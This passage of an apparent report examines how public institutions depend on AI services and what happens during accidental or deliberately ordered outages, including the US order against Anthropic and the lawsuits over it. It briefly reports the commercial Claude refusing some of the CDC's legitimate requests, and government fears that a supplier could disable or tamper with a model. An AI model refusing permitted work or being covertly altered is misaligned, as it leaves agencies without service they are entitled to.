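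Separate machines protect government users from a surge in public demand and from a fault at a data centre they do not use. They offer less protection from a defect in the model or in software that both the government and public services run. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that errors on that model affected the public services and Claude for Government together on 25 February 2026. IsDown's *Claude for Government not loading* (2026) lists a separate 32-minute failure of Claude for Government on the same day. The excerpted uptime figures average over such days, so they can hide an hour of serious errors.

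An agency that moves to a separate service no longer loses Claude when the public service goes down, but it now shares a smaller service with other agencies. If that service goes down, all of those agencies lose Claude at once while private companies keep working. AWS's GovCloud regions work similarly. In both cases, the agencies probably gain more from the better uptime than they lose from sharing, as long as outages stay short.

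### Three services in one morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all failing for the same 93 minutes. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated the overlap from the companies' incident records.

| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
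| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | 16:15 to 16:55 (sources differ) | A routing error |

Only Grok's failure has a publicly established cause, and that explanation is incomplete. SpaceXAI did not disclose what went wrong in Memphis, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

Grok and Claude plausibly failed from a shared cause. SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners", without naming them, and Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceXAI in Memphis. The two services also began to fail within seven minutes of each other. But Anthropic did not say which infrastructure had failed, and it has other hosts. Either company could confirm or rule out the link.

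The case for including ChatGPT is much weaker, because it failed more than an hour later and OpenAI gave a different explanation. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure reported no downtime that day, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were running normally. Rigsby, in *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages*, does mention problems at Azure in the same period but notes that nobody had confirmed a shared cause. Some users also had trouble with Gemini, though according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Google's record of cloud incidents showed nothing for Gemini that day.

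As a rough estimate, suppose each service is down 1% of the time, which is close to the figure for claude.ai. If all three fail independently, they are all down together for about half a minute a year, so an overlap of 93 minutes would be astonishing. If one failure in Memphis stopped both Claude and Grok, only two independent causes have to coincide. Two services that are each down 1% of the time overlap for about 53 minutes a year, so an overlap of 93 minutes would be unremarkable. Outages also tend to happen in working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes, which makes coincidences more likely. The simplest explanation is one shared failure in Memphis and an unrelated fault at OpenAI, though the evidence does not prove it.

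For an office whose back-up plan was to switch from Claude to ChatGPT, the cause made no difference that morning.

### Switching to another model

In one respect AI inference is easier to replace than email or a database, because a model normally needs only what the user sends with the request. A court's mailboxes, by contrast, contain messages that no other company has, and a hospital's database contains its patients' records. If one AI provider fails, a benefits official can send the same 60-page file to another and may get an equally useful summary.

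Switching is harder in the middle of a task. During a long conversation, the machine keeps several gigabytes of intermediate results in memory to avoid reprocessing the conversation. *LLMs in Cloud* describes moving such a session as prohibitive compared with moving an ordinary web request. A substitute can restart from the text of the conversation if the application has saved it, but that takes extra computing when many other customers may be doing the same.

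Another obstacle is that institutions write detailed instructions, or prompts, and adjust them until a particular model does the task well. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested whether prompts tuned for one model to solve chess puzzles also work on others. One model's prompt improved all seven of the other models. The prompt tuned for another model, Flash Lite, brought the largest improvement on its own model but made five of the others worse.

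In a test of whether one statement follows from another, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that prompts tuned for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, compared with the model's ordinary performance, and left about 90% of the individual answers unchanged. That loss of accuracy is small if the model is writing a first draft of a letter, but changes to a tenth of its answers would matter if it were sorting urgent cases from routine ones. Neither experiment used the work of a public office, so an institution would have to test its own prompts.

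The official also needs an account with the second provider, permission to send it personal data, and an application that can reach it. Ticong suggests that organisations temporarily remove their main model from a workflow and see whether staff can still finish the task. They would then find missing permissions before an outage.

Some organisations automate the switch with gateway software such as LiteLLM or OpenRouter, which sends each request to an available provider, but the gateway then becomes another shared dependency. Pandey and Singh describe a fault in how LiteLLM handled usage limits. When a provider returned an error, the software could fail to reduce its count of requests in progress, and after enough errors it would lock customers out permanently. The defect was harmless while providers were healthy, so it was most likely to appear during the kind of outage the gateway was meant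 to handle.

### When a failed provider's customers move

Even a gateway that works perfectly can reroute requests only if another provider has capacity for them. Inference chips are expensive, so providers have a strong reason to keep them busy, and there may be little spare capacity when a large competitor fails.

Three hypothetical providers carry 50, 30 and 20 units of demand. Each has 20% more capacity than it needs, so they can handle 60, 36 and 24 units. If the largest fails and all its customers move to the other two, those two must serve 100 units of demand with 60 units of capacity.

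| Provider that fails | Demand that has to move | Spare capacity at the other two | Requests left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Middle | 30 | 14 | 16 |
| Smallest | 20 | 16 | 4 |

Which users go without an answer depends on how the two healthy providers ration their capacity. If they treat all requests alike and the load spreads evenly, they answer 60% of them. Their existing customers then lose 40% of their requests, even though their own provider is working. If the providers serve existing customers first, those customers lose nothing, but the newcomers get only ten of the 50 units they need. Retries could make either outcome worse by taking up machine time.

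The two smaller providers would need 100% spare capacity to absorb the failure completely. In general, if the failed provider served a share *m* of all demand, the others need spare capacity equal to *m*/(1 − *m*) of their normal load. For a provider with a fifth of the market, that is 25%. The cost of a reserve therefore rises steeply as the market becomes more concentrated, and no provider has much reason to pay for machines that sit idle until a competitor fails.

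The example is too pessimistic in assuming that everyone moves, since many customers have no second provider and would wait. But in the example, just a fifth of the largest provider's demand would fill all the spare capacity at the other two. As more institutions arrange a second provider, more will try to move at once, so a plan that works for one office may stop working when others adopt it.

Overload of this kind does happen within a single company. In Microsoft's November outage, gateway servers passed their load to one another until most stopped responding. On 14 July, OpenAI sent too much web traffic to a small part of its capacity, and ChatGPT became unavailable to some users even though the company had other machines.

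The idea that one provider's failure can overload another remains a hypothesis. After the failures of 3 September, some people on X suggested that users of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it. ChatGPT did fail last, which fits this explanation, but OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Mathrubhumi reported that day that there was no verified evidence that a surge from Claude had caused the failure. The best test would be to examine ChatGPT's incoming traffic between 13:23 and 14:43 UTC, when Claude was already failing and ChatGPT was not.

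## How far public institutions depend on AI and whether they can work without it

The harm from an AI outage depends on the task, how soon staff have to finish it, and whether they can still do it themselves. When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for 93 minutes on 3 September 2026, a judge who used one of them to find precedents could search a legal database instead, but an office that left most of its decisions to the same model could have done little except wait.

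### Three degrees of dependence

AI is a convenience if staff often do a task without it and lose only a little time when it fails. It is the usual way of doing a task if staff nearly always use it but could still do the work themselves, more slowly. It is the only practical way if the institution could not finish the work in time without it, because no staff know how to do it, too few people are left, or there is too much to do. One institution can have tasks of all three kinds. For example, a police force might use AI as a convenience for press releases but be unable to sort its online crime reports without it.

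An AI research assistant is normally a convenience for a judge, who still has to read the cases it finds on a point of law. If it fails, the judge or a law clerk can search a database. Judges occasionally have less time. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli, in Florida, recently used an AI tool in the middle of a hearing to research a question that had just come up. Without the tool, a judge in that position could take a break or rule later.

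Police report drafting probably falls into the middle degree. Software turns the sound from an officer's body camera into a draft, which the officer corrects. If the software fails, officers write the reports themselves. If 40 officers on a shift each write three reports, and each report takes 25 minutes longer, the force loses 50 hours, but most of the reports can wait a day. A prosecutor who has to decide whether to hold a suspect may need one that night, so a supervisor would have to put those reports first.

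Emergency call centres can depend on automated triage to any degree. If the software only suggests a priority while a call-taker talks to the caller, the call-taker can use a printed list of questions when it fails. But if the software answers calls by itself and the centre has cut its staff to match, callers will have to wait, and an outage of a few minutes may be enough to paralyse the service. A benefits office that relies just as heavily on AI to decide claims can lose a whole morning without being paralysed if the law gives it several weeks to decide.

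Newsrooms are somewhere in between, because their deadlines are often hours away. A reporter whose transcription tool fails can listen to the recording again, but the delay may keep a story out of the evening bulletin. A missed story would matter more in a wider outage, when people need the local news to find out which number to call.

An office can also depend completely on AI without depending on one supplier, as long as it can switch to a second model.

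### Courts

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. Of those who replied, 38.4% had never used any of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, and only 22.4% used AI weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, which 30% of judges reported for themselves and about 40% for others in their chambers.

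Judges with an interest in AI may have been more likely to reply. The weekly and daily users were about 25 people, or 5% of everyone the researchers asked, so regular use could be much rarer than the headline figure suggests. But the survey is a year old, and use has probably grown since. At the time, an AI outage would have been an inconvenience for most of these judges and might have slowed the work of a minority. The published findings show how often judges use AI and what they use it for, but not how well they would manage without it.

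Judges preferred AI tools made for legal work, including those in established research services such as Westlaw. If only the AI assistant fails, a judge can still search the same service by keyword, but if the whole service fails, the judge would lose both the assistant and keyword search.

### Federal agencies

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 3,611 uses in the 2025 lists, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. It reports 105% growth since 2024, whereas Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%, from a higher 2024 figure. Some of the growth probably comes from better reporting. NASA's listed uses alone rose from about 18 to 425, according to FedScoop.

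Many of the listed uses are in work where an outage could do harm. Brookings counts 170 law enforcement uses at the Justice Department and 86 at Homeland Security, along with 17 uses at the Social Security Administration that support benefits and other services. But of all the uses for which agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60% were still pilots or had not yet reached the pilot stage. An outage at the end of 2025 would therefore have interrupted far fewer services than one would expect from the total.

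Agencies' lists of AI uses are a poor measure of dependence, because a chatbot that a few people try out counts the same as a system that sorts thousands of claims. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from OMB, the White House budget office, requires agencies to report whether each deployed "high-impact" use has a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. A system that shuts down safely could satisfy this and still leave a day's claims undecided. None of the reporting questions covers how many cases a system handles or whether staff could do the work without it. Yet in its policy memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB tells agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses also lacked some of the required risk information.

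The high-impact label applies when the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision, so it does not identify the uses that an office could least do without. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies removed the highest risk label from 32 uses, including systems that help FBI field offices triage threats. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. An office may still need such a system. For example, an agent may personally decide which threats to investigate but be unable to read every tip unless software sorts them first.

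Agencies can report the most widespread uses of AI together, without describing each one. These include transcribing meetings, drafting documents, summarising reports and sorting incoming email. Most are conveniences or tasks that staff can do by hand, so an outage would slow many offices a little. Losing email sorting could be more serious if staff rely on it to find urgent messages.

The federal lists leave out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and state and local bodies. State and local bodies run most American courts, police forces and emergency call centres, so the lists are least useful for understanding the institutions where a delay of minutes matters most.

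### What happens when people lose AI for a few days

In the 2026 study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to work for four days without AI models. Their work slowed, often by more than they had expected. Some accepted lower quality, put tasks off until the four days were over, or dropped them. One student had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due. AI had become her only practical way to code, although she could do other tasks without it.

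A sample of ten volunteers cannot show how common such dependence is. The volunteers also knew in advance when they would lose the models, so they could avoid a bad week, as the student did, whereas a benefits office gets no such warning of an outage.

*Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study that found much less disruption when Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023. The study looked at Italian programmers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Losing ChatGPT made no significant overall difference to the quantity or quality of their work, and the less experienced programmers improved. But ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so few people had reorganised their work around it or had time to forget how they worked before. The result is reassuring for offices that have just started to use AI, but it is weak evidence about those that have used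 it for years.

### How an office loses its manual fallback

Hospitals and dispatchers that went back to paper in the CrowdStrike and Microsoft outages had lost the systems they used to record and send information, but their staff still knew how to treat a patient or choose an ambulance. If AI makes part of these judgments, an outage also takes away some of the knowledge that made working on paper possible.

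*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) describes how an accounting firm in northern Europe lost a skill it had automated. For seven years, the firm had used a program to calculate depreciation on its clients' buildings and equipment and to prepare the tax reports. The program was ordinary automation rather than a modern AI model, but it did a task that requires expert judgement. It worked so well that the accountants stopped checking its reports, although they remained legally responsible for them. In 2015 managers dropped the program to simplify the firm's software, without realising how much the staff relied on it. Even experienced accountants then struggled to do the work in spreadsheets, and the firm had to rebuild the skill slowly by practising on real cases.

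The firm had taken sensible precautions, but they didn't preserve the accountants' knowledge. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. A specialist ran training to keep the other accountants' knowledge up to date, but one of them recalled not paying attention because the software already handled the rules. The specialist left soon after the firm dropped the program. The case shows that training is a weak protection if people don't have to use what they learn, though the evidence comes from 25 interviews at one firm and its suppliers and advisers, so it can't show how often this happens.

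Job cuts can remove the manual fallback much faster. Brookings notes that the Trump administration explicitly linked AI to cuts in the federal workforce through its Department of Government Efficiency. An office that cuts jobs because AI does the work loses its capacity to do that work manually on the day those employees leave, however skilled the remaining staff are.

Paper forms are easier to replace than staff, but an inexperienced helper can use them to see what to ask. If applicants have been explaining their circumstances to a chatbot, the office may have no up-to-date form to print.

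An office can lose the ability to handle its workload without AI even if it keeps all its staff and forms. Suppose its staff used to decide 500 cases a day and now decide 1,000 with AI, and applications have grown to match. In an outage, the same staff could decide only half the cases. Managers could easily overlook this loss because nobody decided to give up the fallback.

### Evidence that skills fade

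The best-known evidence on fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the software was switched on or off according to the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

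The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Lost skill is only one possible explanation. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises the published criticisms, adds that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. Lost skill also does not easily explain why doctors using the software found adenomas in only 25.3%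 of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. A change in patients or workload could explain both declines.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, one of the letters doctors and ethicists sent to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably does one part. They considered this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is unavailable. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their own study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

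A newer trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used the software and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, and their results afterwards were not significantly different from before they used it. However, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss, and the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23%.

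The two studies also tested different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors used it on some days and not on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. In an outage of a few hours, however, staff are more like the Polish doctors, because they used AI the day before and expect it back the next day.

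Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how people perform after suddenly losing an AI assistant. In the better controlled of their two experiments with fractions, the researchers took the assistant away from one group without warning. That group solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had the assistant. Participants who had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%. The experiment lasted a quarter of an hour, which is too short for anyone to forget fractions, so missed practice or lower effort is a better explanation. Participants received the same pay for right and wrong answers, whereas a benefits officer has stronger reasons to keep trying.

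The risk is probably greater for people who learn a job with AI from the start. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reviews several experiments on learning. In one, nearly 1,000 high-school students had unrestricted use of an AI tutor. Their practice grades rose by 48%, but they scored 17% lower than the other students in an exam without the tutor. In another, programmers who learned a new tool with AI averaged about 50% in a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who learned without it. An office could therefore remain able to work without AI for years because some staff remember how, then lose that ability when they retire.

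None of these experiments studied clerks or benefits officers. A clerk can look up a forgotten rule, which should make office skills easier to recover than the ability to spot a growth on a moving image. But a clerk whose cases go straight to AI gets no practice at all, while the Polish doctors still did every examination themselves. The accounting firm is the closest comparison with office work, and its staff had lost the skill badly enough to need retraining.

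Real outages cannot reliably show how much skill offices lose by relying on AI, because the fault that causes an outage can also make the work harder. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes introducing an AI tool to different teams in random order and testing the teams at intervals without it. A government about to introduce AI office by office could do this at modest extra cost.

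### The backlog after one lost day

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 cases a day. AI decides 800 and staff decide the other 200, which is all they can manage. If the AI is unavailable for a day, 800 cases are left waiting. Another 1,000 cases still arrive each day after the AI is restored, so if the office can then decide 1,100 a day, it needs eight days to clear the backlog.

If the office takes the oldest cases first, no case is more than a day late. It clears all 800 delayed cases on the first day after the outage, along with 300 of the new ones. The other 700 wait until the next day, when they delay 600 newer cases, and so on, until 3,600 cases have each been a day late. If the office takes new cases first, only the original 800 are late, but the last of them wait eight days. Either order is a disruption if the law allows several weeks for a decision. If the limit is two days,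 taking new cases first would make 600 decisions miss the deadline.

Staffing changes the result considerably. Suppose the office has 20 officers, each of whom decides ten cases a day and can decide five more by working overtime.

| Staffing | Decided on the lost day | Left waiting | Extra cases a day afterwards | Recovery from one lost day | Recovery from three lost days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
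| 20 officers | 200 | 800 | 100 | 8 days | 24 days |
| 10 officers, with AI normally deciding 900 cases | 100 | 900 | 50 | 18 days | 54 days |
| 20 officers, plus 20 borrowed during the outage | 400 | 600 | 100 | 6 days | 18 days |
| 20 officers, plus 20 borrowed until the backlog is gone | 400 | 600 | 300 | 2 days | 6 days |

Halving the number of officers more than doubles the recovery time, because the office builds up a larger backlog and clears it more slowly. The longest estimate, 54 days, is also optimistic, since nobody can work 50% more than usual for that long. Officers borrowed from a neighbouring office help most if they stay after the AI comes back. They must still know how to decide a case, and in a common-mode failure their own office may need them.

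Deciding every case by hand would take 100 officers. Few governments would pay 80 extra people all year to cover a few lost days, so a realistic fallback has to rely on people who normally do other work.

Once service returns, the AI might also clear the backlog itself. If it can decide 800 extra cases overnight and nobody has to check them, the office will have caught up by morning. Recovery takes days if an officer must approve each decision, or if the provider limits each customer's use because thousands of other offices are catching up at the same time.

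With so few officers, it matters which cases they choose on the lost day. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cases are urgent. If the officers pick cases at random, they will decide about ten of the urgent ones. If they know which cases are urgent, they can decide all 50 and still have time for 150 others. But the AI may normally identify the urgent cases too. At one minute per case, sorting a day's applications by hand would take nearly 17 hours of staff time, unless the application form already asks whether the case is urgent.

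## Outages caused by a decision or an attack

If a benefits office loses its AI model because of a fault, it can put staff on overtime and plan to catch up, because the supplier is trying to restore the service. If someone cut the office off deliberately, there may be nobody trying to restore it, and a plan to catch up in eight days is then of little use.

Staff lose the service whether an outage is accidental or deliberate, but whoever orders an outage can choose whom it affects, when it starts and how long it lasts, and may keep the service themselves. Microsoft's November failure cut off email on the same morning for British ministries and the parliament that questions them, whereas a government that orders a supplier to disconnect a court still has its own email. Deliberate outages also make calculations that treat failures as independent less reliable, because an attacker or a government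 can make two unrelated systems fail together, or wait until the fallback is weakest.

### The order to stop using Anthropic's models

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, and he barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Both men made their announcements on social media, and the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduces their posts.

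Anthropic's contract terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for anything lawful and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Hegseth had also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

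Civilian agencies acted within hours or days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. The General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI. That single decision removed the models for every agency that relied on the platform. By the end of the next week, the Treasury had removed the models and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended Claude for Government. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. The judge found that eight civilian agencies had issued orders to end their use of Anthropic's products, and that five more had taken steps that were not clearly final.

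Much less is known about what replaced the models. On 2 March the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This work is better done before a cut-off. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that some members had to re-engineer their products. In late March FedScoop reported that Anthropic knew of six agencies that had ended contracts or stopped using its technology, and ten more that still had contracts or used its tools through other companies.

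### The government's case and the company's

The Pentagon's order made a loss of service certain, and the Pentagon justified it partly by the risk that Anthropic would deliberately cause one at a worse time. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He pointed out that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports connected this with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

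Anthropic replied that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed it. Its limits on use were only contractual, and it had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and argued that the government was punishing it for saying so publicly.

The evidence on the remote switch favours Anthropic. The government offered nothing to rebut the company's account and later shifted to a narrower concern, that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. That concern is harder to dismiss, because a customer can run an installed model without its maker but needs the maker's cooperation to get a better one. However, the government also conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Replacing Claude with a competitor's model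 would leave the Pentagon with the same technical exposure, but to a company it trusts more.

A supplier can also withhold part of a service without meaning to. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. The model was running normally, so an outage tracker would probably have shown nothing. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

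### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two different laws, which led to two cases with opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. Fortune (2026) reported that her order would take effect after a week and did not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had done more than the law on supply chain risks allows. Her ruling leaves agencies free to drop Anthropic by lawful means.

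The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned a broader law from 2018. In April the court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case. It weighed a contained financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the reasoning quoted by MeriTalk. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. The majority held that a supplier can pose a supply chain risk without a bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

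The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Civilian agencies may use Claude for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

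### An outage or a managed replacement?

For the Pentagon, the order was closer to a managed replacement than to an outage. PBS reported that Anthropic had to keep supplying the service for up to six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms. In early March the department's chief information officer set a 180-day deadline for removing it, which passed at the start of September. Removal was still under way when the appeals court ruled on 25 September. The litigation may explain some of the delay, but the delay suggests that six months is not a long time to remove a deeply embedded model.

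Civilian staff who lost Claude on a Friday afternoon had an outage of about five weeks, if their agency restored access as soon as Lin's first order took effect. The government's lawyers described the agencies' actions as "internal IT housekeeping, choosing amongst optional AI models". Lin rejected that as a legal defence, but it may fairly describe how little most offices depended on Claude at the time, since many federal uses of AI were still pilots. Her account of the facts mentions no agency that missed a statutory deadline, but that is only weak evidence that none did, because the case was about harm to Anthropic.

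The order as a whole fell between the two. Agencies with no part in the dispute lost the models first, and the department that had quarrelled with Anthropic kept them longest, a pattern that no accident would have produced. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began to deploy Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, in April.

### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

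Trump's order against Anthropic targeted a supplier, but an order can also target the customer. In February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions targeting the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague over its actions against the US and Israel. The sanctions applied to its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, personally.

According to court staff cited in the Associated Press report *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025), Microsoft cancelled Khan's email address and he moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. His bank accounts in Britain were also blocked.

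Microsoft disputes part of this. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine reports that Microsoft stayed in contact with the ICC while Khan's account was being disconnected. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*, citing DataNews, gives another version, in which Microsoft said the ICC itself had moved Khan's email to Proton.

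In all these accounts, Khan stopped using his Microsoft mailbox, but they differ on who disconnected it. Smith's denial concerns services to the court as a whole, so it is compatible with the loss of one mailbox. There is no good evidence that the ICC as a whole lost its email. Losing one mailbox disrupted the court, but the mailbox belonged to the official who directed its prosecutions, and a technical fault would be very unlikely to affect only him.

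The ICC then decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative. Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* describes the move as pre-emptive, because the US was reportedly considering sanctions on the whole court. The ICC could choose its own timetable, but an institution already under such sanctions might not have been able to.

### Court portals taken offline as a precaution

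A supplier may also shut down a working service as a precaution against greater harm. Journal Technologies provides online services to courts in several American states. On 13 November 2026, it noticed suspicious automated activity aimed at its public portals. Microsoft's email came back the same day, but the two events have no known connection. *Public online court portals down across California* (Stover, 2026) reports that the company advised its customers to take the portals offline while it investigated. Portals went down in Sacramento, Alameda and Kern counties, among others, and the outage appeared to affect municipal courts in Las Vegas and Spokane.

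The coupling factor was the shared supplier, as in the earlier outages, but here the courts went offline together because they followed the same advice. The advice was probably sensible, because court records can include psychiatric evaluations and custody arrangements. Nobody can make stolen records private again, whereas a judge can usually forgive a late filing. But a supplier will tend to be cautious, since it could be blamed for a data theft, while a shutdown mostly harms the courts and their users. Journal Technologies said it had found no evidence that criminal justice information was exposed.

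The courts fell back on paper and in-person filing, and the shutdown seems to have disrupted their work without stopping it. EconoTimes' *Alameda and Marin Courts Suspend Online Portals After Suspicious Activity* (2026) reports that Alameda told people to bring urgent filings in person and Marin required paper for criminal and juvenile cases. In Los Angeles, the reservation system for civil cases and an electronic filing portal were still down five days later, according to *LA Court Online Services Remain Offline After Security Incident* (2026). Ventura County's court kept operating and its other online services stayed up, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *VC Superior Court remains partially down due to possible cyberattack* (2026).

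In King County, which includes Seattle, poor information made the disruption worse. The county's courts closed their portals on 13 November and expected to reopen them on the 29th. Steen (2026), in *Portal holding sensitive records remains offline over Holidays*, found that public notices continued to blame "maintenance" for a week after the supplier disclosed the incident. One woman tried to pay a ticket online and then by telephone before leaving her hourly-paid job early to go to the courthouse. People who know that the portal will be closed for two weeks can go to the counter on the first day, rather than trying again the next day because they think it is down for maintenance.

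### The attack that stopped bankruptcy notices

A month earlier, an attack had stopped the notices that every federal bankruptcy court sends to tell creditors about a case. The courts share a single Bankruptcy Noticing Center, run by the defence company BAE Systems, to produce and send these notices. The outage began on 9 October and stopped both electronic and paper notices, but courts still accepted filings and held hearings, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyber incident halts U.S. bankruptcy court notices nationwide* (2026). The center's websites were also offline, as Greig (2026) reported in *Federal bankruptcy courts dealing with outages after contractor cyberattack*.

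A court that keeps holding hearings without sending notices may harm people who aren't present, since a creditor who never hears about a bankruptcy can miss the deadline for claiming money. The judiciary responded by declaring a bankruptcy rules emergency, which allowed judges to extend deadlines so that the disruption wouldn't halt proceedings. Hospitals don't have this option when a patient is bleeding and treatment can't wait.

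On 26 October, 17 days after the outage began, the center was due to start processing a backlog that went back to 7 October. Greig's *Federal bankruptcy courts contractor says no data stolen during cyber intrusion* (2026) reports that paper notices would go out in waves and that the delayed ones would carry a warning that they were late. BAE said the attackers had extracted no data and no other systems were affected. The courts all lost this function at once because they had given it to the same contractor, even though they had kept their own buildings, staff and case files.

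### Strikes on data centres

In 2026, drones struck AWS data centres in the Middle East. AWS physically separates its availability zones, which protects well against accidents because they rarely happen at two sites on the same day. The separation protects less well against an attacker who can target several sites in one region.

The effect of such a strike on a public service depends on where the service keeps its standby machines. A ministry with everything in one building is as exposed as the South Korean government was in Daejeon. One that has spread its systems over several zones can survive the loss of one zone, but it needs a second region if the attacker reaches the others. This may be hard to arrange where the law requires public data to stay in the country and the supplier has only one region there. The law would then protect the data from foreign governments but keep every copy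 within reach of the same war.

An attack can also delay repairs. Engineers can usually start work immediately after an accident, but they may be unable to enter a damaged building safely while attacks continue, and the attacker can strike the same place again.

### When a second supplier helps

A second supplier protects well against accidental loss of the first if the two do not share a host, a login system or another layer. Its value against a deliberately ordered outage depends on whom the order targets and which suppliers must obey it.

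| Cause of the outage | Second supplier in the same country | Second supplier in another country |
|---|---|---|
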